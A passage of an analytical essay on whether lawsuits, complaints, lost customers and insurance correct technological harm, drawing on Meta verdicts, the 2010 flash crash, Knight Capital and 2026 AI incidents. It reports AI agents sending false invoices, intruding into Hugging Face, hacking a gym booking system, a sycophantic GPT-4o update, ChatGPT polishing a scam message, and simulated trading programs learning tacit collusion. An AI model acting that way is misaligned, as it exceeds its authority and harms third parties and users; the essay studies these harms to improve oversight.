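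New Mexico almost entirely avoided the problem of proving individual causes. In December 2023 it sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law, which forbids misleading the public. The state could support that claim by comparing what Meta told parents with what Meta knew, without proving which children the apps had made ill. In March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm to mental health, and it set penalties of $375 million. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that in August a judge added $567 million.

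The second sum came from a claim of public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, reports that the money will fund a programme to address the youth mental health crisis in the state, and that the judge also told Meta to delete some accounts. This kind of remedy suits diffuse harm because the money can reach people who would never have known they had a claim.

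The two sums come to $942 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's profit for 2025 at about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days and $6 million in under an hour. The article also reports that investors seemed unconcerned by the judgments.

A later and far larger judgment concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. In September 2026, jurors decided that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its own investigation of outside apps (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). On 21 October a judge ordered the company to pay New Mexico $25 billion, which is five months of Meta's profit and about $12,000 for every resident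 of the state (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach*, 2026). Meta plans to appeal (Katz, *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case*, 2026), and an award that large may well be reduced.

| | Harm to young users | Cambridge Analytica |
|---|---|---|
| The company had evidence | 2019 | December 2015 |
| The public got the fuller story | September 2021 | March 2018 |
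| Jury verdict | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| Time from evidence to verdict | 6 to 7 years | Nearly 11 years |

The dates in the first row are the earliest well-documented ones, so the true delays may be longer. Other consequences sometimes came before a verdict. For example, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy in 2019, sixteen months after the fuller story about Cambridge Analytica came out.

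In both cases, most of the delay came after the public knew. The Facebook Files appeared about two years after the 2019 slide, and the first verdict came about four and a half years after that. This counts against the view that disclosure makes ordinary correction work. If a law had forced Facebook to publish its research in 2019, and everything afterwards had taken just as long, the first verdict would still not have come until 2023 or 2024.

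Delay also weakens the deterrent that Shavell's model relies on. If a company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a dollar of damages paid seven years later costs it only about 51 cents at the start. Meta has not yet exhausted its appeals, so the real discount will be larger.

### What carries over to agents

Some harm from AI agents could be as hard to see as a two-point rise in depression. A shopping agent might steer its users towards products that cost 2 per cent more than equally good ones. Few users would notice an extra 80 cents on a $40 purchase, and those who did could attribute it to chance. To detect the pattern, someone would have to compare thousands of purchases with what people would otherwise have bought. The developer or deployer could easily do this, but would have little reason to publish the result.

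Other harm from agents should be much easier to prove than harm from social media. Depression has many causes, and nobody can identify the moment when Instagram caused it. A false invoice or a break-in is a single act that someone can confirm from a log, so the victim doesn't need statistics about many people to prove it. The dispute over the college study therefore matters little for incidents like the intrusion into Hugging Face, where everyone accepts that the agents did it.

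Exit, or leaving a product, is likely to provide even weaker feedback on AI agents than it did on social media, because most of the third parties in the 2026 incidents had no account to close. Students who didn't use TikTok were in a similar position. They would have paid the most to be rid of it, but they couldn't affect its sales by leaving.

Collective traps could also form around agents. If many job applicants use agents to send out hundreds of applications each, employers will have less time to read each one. An applicant without an agent then has a worse chance than before and may buy one to keep up. Sales would rise partly because the product had made things worse for people without it, and everyone might prefer that nobody had an agent. This is only an analogy with the student experiments, but it is another reason not to treat a growing number of customers as evidence that a product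 does no harm.

Insiders have already mattered in the agent incidents, as Reuters' sources did in the German wiki case. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers, but mainly when the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken that law. An employee who found that an agent was overcharging millions of people by 80 cents each would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

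People have begun to bring similar lawsuits over chatbots, and their lawyers can reuse arguments from the social media trials. But the slow pace of those trials is a bigger problem for agents than for social media. Teenagers were still using Instagram when the juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico reached their verdicts, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, so a verdict that took seven years would concern a system long out of use. It could still compensate victims and make other companies more careful, but it would come too late to stop that system from doing harm.

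## What algorithmic trading shows about speed

Courts took most of a decade to reach verdicts about social media, but an automated trading system can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone works out what is happening. Because exchanges keep a time-stamped record of every order, markets are the best-documented case of machines acting faster than people can respond.

### The flash crash

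On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, an event now called the flash crash. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

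The table is based on the account of the joint report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and on the extracts in a later study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. "Fast traders" are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | The Dow Jones index was down 2.5%, and orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion |
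| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and the price fell about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, and the price fell another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds |
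| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and prices steadied and began to rise |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop |

The mutual fund company's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. That is reasonable if heavy trading means there are many buyers, but fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth also raised the volume. They traded 27,000 contracts in those 15 seconds, about 49 per cent of the total, so about 55,000 changed hands. Nine per cent of that is about 5,000 contracts, but the fast traders together had bought only about 200 more than they sold. Some months earlier, the same company had made a sale of similar size partly by hand, and it took five hours.

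The pause began when the next trades would have moved the price outside a range set by the exchange. Orders to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could take place. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. The exchange had an obvious interest in saying so, but the regulators reached the same conclusion, and the timing supports it. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, so prices recovered while the original seller was still in the market.

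Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the pause. The pause covered only the E-mini, and the damage then moved to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had shut themselves down, and some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and Finra, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from their earlier level, so somebody who had sold at half price got nothing back.

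In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. The researchers used confidential records of more than 15,000 accounts from the CFTC, where several of them had worked. They identified 16 fast accounts from trading on the three days before the crash. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on quiet days or during the crash, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The second-by-second relation between their trading and price movements was the same during the collapse as earlier in the week, although a slower group of middlemen did change its pattern.

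Anyone who had inspected one of those 16 accounts that afternoon would therefore have found a program behaving as usual. The harm came from many programs reacting to one another when there were few buyers. Similarly, a single AI agent's log could look normal even when a group of agents fails together.

### The trader who had already been noticed

The joint report called the mutual fund company's sale the main trigger. CME disputed that, and Fortune (2016) describes wide criticism of the conclusion. On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

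Sarao had paid for changes to ordinary trading software. The modified software placed four to six very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that nobody could accept them. Other traders saw what looked like many contracts for sale and the price dipped, while Sarao made real trades that profited from the dip. According to the FBI affidavit in the case, *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (LaBerta, 2015), these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders in the hours before the crash. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

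How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still uncertain. He switched off his main program at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, five minutes before the trading pause, but kept placing other false orders until 2:45. Dennis Dick, a trader quoted in elEconomista's *UK speed trader arrested over role in 2010 flash crash*, accepted that Sarao might have played a part but thought it absurd that every trading system would stop buying because of one apparent seller. Experts still disagreed about the cause five years later, even though investigators had an almost complete record of the crash.

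Every order on the exchange carried a code that identified the trader, so it was not difficult to trace the orders to Sarao. CME first contacted him in March 2009 about orders that he entered and cancelled before the market opened. In March 2010 it told his broker that he had generated 1,613 error messages in five minutes, apparently because other traders were trying to accept orders he had already withdrawn. The broker's compliance staff saw that he was deleting a huge number of orders every second. Sarao replied that he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. CME reminded him in a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, that orders had to be genuine. That July a German exchange asked whether he used a program to cancel orders, and he falsely said he did everything by hand.

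According to the CFTC, Sarao continued spoofing until at least April 2015, used the layering program on more than 400 trading days, and had made over $40 million in E-mini profits since April 2010. Identifiers had linked the orders to him, but the process failed when the people who questioned him accepted his answers. A consumer agency that traced false invoices to the directory company could make the same mistake by believing the company's assurance that a clerk had typed the wrong address.

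An anonymous outside whistleblower eventually prompted the case. His lawyers, Hagens Berman, say he spent hundreds of hours analysing trading data and took the results to the CFTC. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* criticises the regulators for missing what he found and asks how he obtained confidential data. Few outsiders could have found the time and data to do the same work.

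He also had a financial reason to do it that most victims lack. A trader whom Sarao misled lost a little on each trade and had no way of knowing it. Under American law, a successful CFTC whistleblower receives between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties collected, according to City A.M.'s *Why the “flash crash” whistleblower is in line for millions*. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 (CFTC, 2016), and Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation* reports that a court ordered him to pay $38.6 million. If the government had collected all of it, the reward would have been between $3.9 million and $11.6 million. A reward based on the total harm gives one person a reason to investigate a loss that is too small for any single victim to pursue. None of the AI incident-reporting laws described earlier offers such a reward.

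### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, nearly put itself out of business on the morning of 1 August 2012. The details are in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had written new software for the program that split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new software to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest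 the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg therefore started trading and kept going after the orders were complete.

Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

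The first warning had arrived before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the faulty program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. The staff had about 89 minutes before trading began at 9:30, almost twice as long as the failure lasted.

Once trading started, senior staff quickly saw positions building up in an account meant for unmatched trades. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the positions came from. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

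The average rate of loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

At that rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to $51 million, and taking an hour would have raised it to $613 million. The loss after an hour would probably have been even higher, because the attempted repair had spread the fault to more servers. In most settings an hour is a fast response. Hugging Face detected its intruder faster than any other victim of the 2026 agent incidents, and it needed about two days.

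An automatic stop would have been much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to a system that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up evenly, the account passed its limit in about a second.

Ordinary correction worked on Knight in one respect, because the company that made the mistake bore nearly all the harm at once. In terms of Shavell's model, no victim had to find the company, complain or sue. Investors put in $400 million within days to keep Knight in business, and it merged with a rival the following year. The SEC (2013) also fined it $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the error had already cost.

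Yet Knight had changed little after a similar warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 it mistakenly left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had limited its responses to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Anthropic's first corrections in 2026 were also narrow, and Knight had a stronger incentive to look further because it had lost its own money.

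Outsiders were also affected to some extent. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Some people who traded those shares that morning got a worse price than they should have and others got a better one, and probably few of them knew why.

### Costs too small to feel

Fast trading can also cost people money every day, even without a crash. When the price of the E-mini rises, the fastest trader can buy shares at the old price before sellers withdraw their offers, which economists call latency arbitrage. Traders who post offers protect themselves by charging everybody slightly more.

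Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured this cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data would not have shown it, because when several firms race for one outdated offer, the data contain a single trade that looks like any other. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which could require the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message it had received, including the failed ones. Orders that arrived a few millionths of a second too late showed that a race had taken place.

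"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" examined 43 trading days in 2015 and found that traders raced to act on the same price change about once a minute in each large company's shares. These races made up roughly a fifth of all trading. They cost 0.0042 per cent of the value traded, or 42 pence on a trade of £10,000, which added up to about £60 million a year in Britain alone. No investor would notice 42 pence, and one who did could not have shown where it went, so complaints could never have revealed this harm. A rule requiring companies to report incidents could not have revealed it either, because every system was working as its owner intended.

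Outsiders can sometimes find such a harm in public data. Until 1997 American shares traded in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined dealers' quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares in 1991. For 70 of them, the dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Dealers earn the gap between their buying and selling prices, and avoiding odd eighths kept that gap at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. Shares on the New York exchange showed no such pattern. Christie and Schultz found no innocent explanation and suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

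Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Almost at once, dealers in several of the best-known shares, including Microsoft and Intel, began using odd eighths, and the gap in those shares fell by nearly half. Investors sued, and the dealers eventually settled for about $1 billion. The Justice Department also investigated and heard recordings of dealers pressuring colleagues who broke the convention.

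This is the most encouraging case for social feedback in the history of trading, because two academics, the press and the courts corrected a harm that no investor had noticed. The correction depended on prices that anyone could study, a second market to compare them with, and human dealers who talked on recorded phone lines.

Trading programs that learn for themselves may not leave that last kind of evidence. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several programs learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on private information. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate, but they often settled on trading cautiously, which earned all of them more than competition would have.

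The programs reached this result in two ways. In some markets, each program learned to hold back as long as prices suggested that the others were doing so, and to trade aggressively for a while if the others seemed not to be. In noisier markets, the programs all made the same mistake. After losing money on an aggressive trade through bad luck, a program would avoid such trades, even though they would have made money on average. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all traded too cautiously, and none undercut the others.

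These simulations do not show that real trading firms' programs collude. But American competition law generally prohibits agreements to collude, and the simulated programs made no agreement. Even if someone detected the inflated profits and traced them to particular programs, they would have no obvious claim against the programs' owners.

### Brakes that need no explanation

Regulators acted on the flash crash before they knew who or what had caused it. Two weeks after the crash, Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told the Senate that the exchanges were preparing to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. The first rules for these pauses took effect on 10 June, 35 days after the crash, nearly four months before the joint report and almost five years before Sarao's arrest.

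An automatic trading pause responds to the size of a price movement, so it works without the tracing that complaints and lawsuits depend on. It is equally effective whether the cause is fraud, a software fault or honest panic. It cannot compensate anybody or remove the cause, but it gives people time to do both.

| Measure | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |
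| Limit up–limit down | A share reaches the edge of a band around its average price over five minutes, 5% either way for most large companies | Blocks trades outside the band, and pauses the share for five minutes if it stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| Pre-trade risk check | An order breaks a limit on price, size or the broker's total exposure | Blocks the order before it reaches an exchange |
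| Consolidated Audit Trail | Nothing, since it records all the time | Lets regulators reconstruct trading afterwards |

Market-wide circuit breakers were introduced after the 1987 crash, but their original thresholds were so high that the flash crash did not trigger them. The current breakers took effect in 2013 and stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Limit up–limit down, which pauses trading in individual shares and funds, also began in 2013 and replaced the pauses introduced in 2010. These pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 of them, and traders struggled to price funds that held shares that were not trading.

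Pre-trade checks were already compulsory when Knight failed. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the company's controls and decided that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate with a drafting error that nobody noticed. The SEC found all this only after the loss. Unlike an exchange's pause, a check inside a trading firm depends on the firm to build it properly.

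Regulators took far longer to build an audit trail than to introduce circuit breakers. The CFTC and SEC staff described in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) how much work it took to reconstruct a few hours of trading from records in different formats. The SEC ordered a single database in 2012. Brokers began sending it their share orders in 2020, and the last major stage came in 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The database covers shares and options but not futures, so the E-mini orders that began the flash crash would still be missing.

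Even a rich, closely regulated industry has found it hard to build and keep this common record, and the system's future has become less certain. Opponents object to its cost and to a government-ordered record of every investor's trades, much as critics worry about the logs of AI agents. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. That July a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's formula for sharing the cost, and the agency later began reviewing the whole system.

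### What markets have that agents lack

Every E-mini trade passes through one exchange, which can halt all trading in the contract at once. AI agents send emails, fill in forms and log in to servers run by thousands of separate organisations, and no one can pause them all. Developers come closest because each can halt its own models, but that would also interrupt every customer whose agent was working properly. A five-second pause in trading does an investor almost no harm, while a hospital might not be able to do without its agents for an hour.

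A market also has a price that everyone watches. When the price falls 5 per cent in a few minutes, a computer can detect an emergency from the price alone. No single number changes whenever an agent sends false invoices or enters a stranger's database. Someone would have to choose a substitute measure, such as the number of new people an agent contacts in a day, and many harmful acts would not affect it.

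Investigators of the flash crash could sequence events to the second, and in Sarao's case to the millisecond. An AI agent's deployer, its developer and each website it uses keep separate records, and they have no duty to synchronise their clocks or use the same format. In the German wiki case, outside researchers had to reconstruct events from the site's edit history.

Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades on the evening of the flash crash because both sides of each trade had accepted rules that allowed it. Some harm by agents can be reversed in a similar way, as when a card company reverses a false charge. But once an agent has published a password or revealed a medical record to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure.

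Pre-trade checks are easier to apply to AI agents than the other measures, because they need neither a common venue nor a common clock. An agent could need a person's approval to bill more than a set number of strangers in a day. With a limit of 20, the directory company's agent would have sent 20 false invoices instead of a thousand, and at the same payment rate, recipients would have lost $72 in total instead of $3,600. As Knight's unconnected $2 million limit illustrates, the agent's software has to enforce such a rule, since no one at the directory company is likely to be watching.

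## Complaints, lost customers and lawsuits over AI products

Most complaints and lawsuits over AI so far concern chatbots, and most of the people harmed were using the product themselves. A user can see what the chatbot wrote, knows which company runs it and can stop paying. People harmed by someone else's agent usually have none of these advantages, so a feedback channel that works well for users may not work for them.

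### An update that lasted five days

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete by Friday, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

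Users' complaints did much to bring this about. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe people reporting online that ChatGPT had encouraged them to stop taking their medication or agreed with conspiracy theories. Enough people posted about the same problem that OpenAI noticed.

Other user feedback had helped cause the fault. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The small group of users who tried the update before release also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company followed the users' response and released the update. If OpenAI had continued to judge the update by ratings alone, it might have counted the change as an improvement.

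Almost everything about this case favoured a quick correction. The fault affected users everywhere at once, and anyone could reproduce it and post the result. People knew the model was OpenAI's, and OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it without anyone else's agreement. By contrast, a business that receives a false $12 invoice from an AI agent sees only one email, can't make the agent repeat the mistake, and doesn't know which company to complain to.

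Even among users, less obvious faults got a slower response. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while talking to ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. Dai and colleagues noted in June 2025 that OpenAI had published no similar account of this problem, which was harder to fix because restoring an old version would not have been enough. They also suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter roughly showed how many people had the same complaint, while the Reddit threads read as separate family tragedies.

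### Faults that users do not notice

A company can also look for dissatisfaction that users never report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, and then to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults.

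Searching the conversations in which mood worsens is useful, but it could still miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 10 per cent of conversations, and ChatGPT breaks a rule in 2 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the search would cover 10,000, which would contain 200 violations. The other 90,000 would contain 900, so the search would find at most 18 per cent of the total.

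Harm to third parties is even harder to find from a user's reactions. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier warned against asking for money, but it wrote a polished version anyway. The search found the conversation only because the messages described the sender's distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The person who would have received the message was not in the conversation, and the search might have missed a scammer who wrote more cheerfully. The directory company in the invoice example would also show no distress while the payments were coming in.

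### Adding up individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a formal version of what happened by accident on Twitter. People report bad experiences with a particular AI system to an organisation that collects the reports over time and looks for patterns. The organisation decides in advance which patterns it would act on and how. For example, a hospital might warn its doctors if an AI note-taker kept making mistakes about pregnancy complications.

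Their model is the American system for reporting illnesses that follow vaccination. People also fall ill for other reasons, so one report proves little, and officials check whether reports about a vaccine are more frequent than expected. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Analysis of the reports later showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single doctor could have established.

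For example, suppose a consumer agency normally receives four reports a month about invoices from unknown senders. If the reports arrive independently, the probability of receiving 12 or more in a month by chance is less than one in a thousand. Twelve reports would therefore justify an inquiry, even though a single report would not.

A developer that runs a reporting system knows when it changed its model and can correct the fault itself, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body can bring publicity or legal pressure, but it may know little beyond what people tell it. It can also fail to make full use of the complaints it collects, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does. The bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned and requires an answer, which may help the person who complained, but academics have found troubling patterns by analysing the same complaints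 together.

Dai and colleagues would let third parties report too, but their proposal suits them less well than users because it relies on reports about a particular system. A patient can usually find out that a clinic uses an AI note-taker, but someone who receives a false invoice may not know that any AI was involved. An agency would have to group reports of such invoices by shared details, such as the wording or the bank account, and then look for the system.

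### Looking for lost customers

If the incidents of 2026 had driven customers away from OpenAI or Anthropic, business spending should show some sign of it. Ramp, an American corporate card and expense software company, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each AI company. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) gives the figures for May and July, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives those for October.

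| Share of Ramp's customers paying | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39% | About 40% | 40.6% |
| Anthropic | 41% | Almost 44% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share held steady in October, the month after Reuters reported on the German wiki. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in the month it disclosed its models' actions on government websites. These businesses also spent slightly more with both companies than in September.

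The sample covers more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them in technology, and leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems. It also cannot show how fast the two companies would have grown without the incidents. But a large loss of customers would probably have been visible. Customers who disliked what OpenAI's agents had done also faced a problem of the kind Hirschman described, because OpenAI's main competitor had disclosed similar incidents.

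Businesses change AI suppliers readily, mostly for reasons that affect them. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, attributed OpenAI's summer recovery to new products that developers liked. He thought Anthropic's most expensive model was struggling because of its cost and strict terms on data storage. Kitson notes that Anthropic had faced criticism for telling users it would keep their data for 30 days. Pressure from customers may have discouraged Anthropic from keeping the records needed to trace harm to third parties.

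Customers can react quickly when they object to something. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in a day on 28 February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Many of the people who removed the app presumably expected no harm to themselves, so customers will sometimes leave a product over its effects on others. The deal was a deliberate choice that they could understand from a headline, and Anthropic had publicly refused to make one with the Pentagon. Customers have less to react to when the harm is an intrusion into a company that most of them have never heard of.

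The size of that reaction is also easy to overstate, because a percentage rise in removals doesn't show how many users left for good. ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than half at the start of the year to 46.4 per cent by the end of May, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). That decline began before the Hugging Face intrusion, so a further fall afterwards would not by itself show that the intrusion drove anyone away.

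A buyer may also have a financial reason to stay with a harmful agent. Suppose one agent saves a business $50,000 a year, and a safer one saves it $49,000 but does $20,000 less harm to outsiders. Society would be $19,000 better off with the safer agent, but the business would lose $1,000 by switching. Switching makes financial sense for the business only if it expects the extra harm to cost it more than $1,000, or 5 per cent of that harm, through lawsuits, fines or damage to its reputation.

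### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers have more reason than most customers to care about harm to outsiders, because they may have to pay for it. Many businesses buy general liability insurance, which covers some claims by other people for injury or damage. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

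An insurer's decision to exclude AI from a policy is weak evidence that AI is doing a lot of harm, because insurers can cover common losses if they can predict them. It is better evidence that insurers don't trust their estimates. They also worry that one fault could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion.

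Buyers whose insurance excludes AI may have to pay for harm an agent does to others, so they may ask harder questions about its safety. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate AI cover, and they could charge lower premiums for safer systems. But exclusions can hurt victims. If the directory company has no insurance and little money, victims may be unable to collect the damages a court awards.

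### From a death to a bankruptcy

The Character.AI case shows how lawsuits can help a product's users. The service lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | A 13-year-old girl in Colorado dies by suicide after using the service |
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old boy in Florida dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot |
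| October 2024 | The boy's mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI, its founders and Google |
| May 2025 | A federal judge allows most of her claims to continue |
| September 2025 | The girl's family sues |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended conversations for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and several other families |
| October 2026 | Character.AI announces its bankruptcy |

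Garcia sued within eight months of her son's death, and the parties agreed to settle 15 months later. That is quick compared with the social media trials. The conversations survived, so she could read what the chatbot had told her son and knew which company ran it. The Colorado family sued almost two years after their daughter's death, when Garcia's case had been in the news for months. Publicity about one injury may again have helped other people recognise their own.

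The company made its largest correction, the restriction on minors, 21 months after the boy's death and before any jury had heard the case. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. The settlements compensated the families but ended their cases without a public trial, which might have established what the company knew.

Futurism reported Character.AI's bankruptcy on 12 October and noted that the company had once been worth more than $1 billion. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and makes people with claims share what is left with its other creditors. Families who recognise a harm in 2027 may therefore recover much less than those who settled in January. Google's part in the settlement shows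 how much a second, richer defendant can help.

OpenAI faces similar claims. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven lawsuits filed in November 2025, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI has acknowledged that some testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, but the lawyers still have to prove what the company knew about the dangers and that the model injured their clients.

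States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the two product liability claims are the most consequential of the case's ten counts. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product, and not speech or a platform, would make it easier for people elsewhere to sue over its defects. Florida's Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

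### Lawsuits on behalf of outsiders

Fewer lawsuits concern people who never used the AI. Patients have sued American health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly refused them treatment their doctors had recommended. Those patients knew that their insurer had refused them. Axios describes an Australian case in which a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place would probably have blamed the gym, and few people would sue anyone over one missed class.

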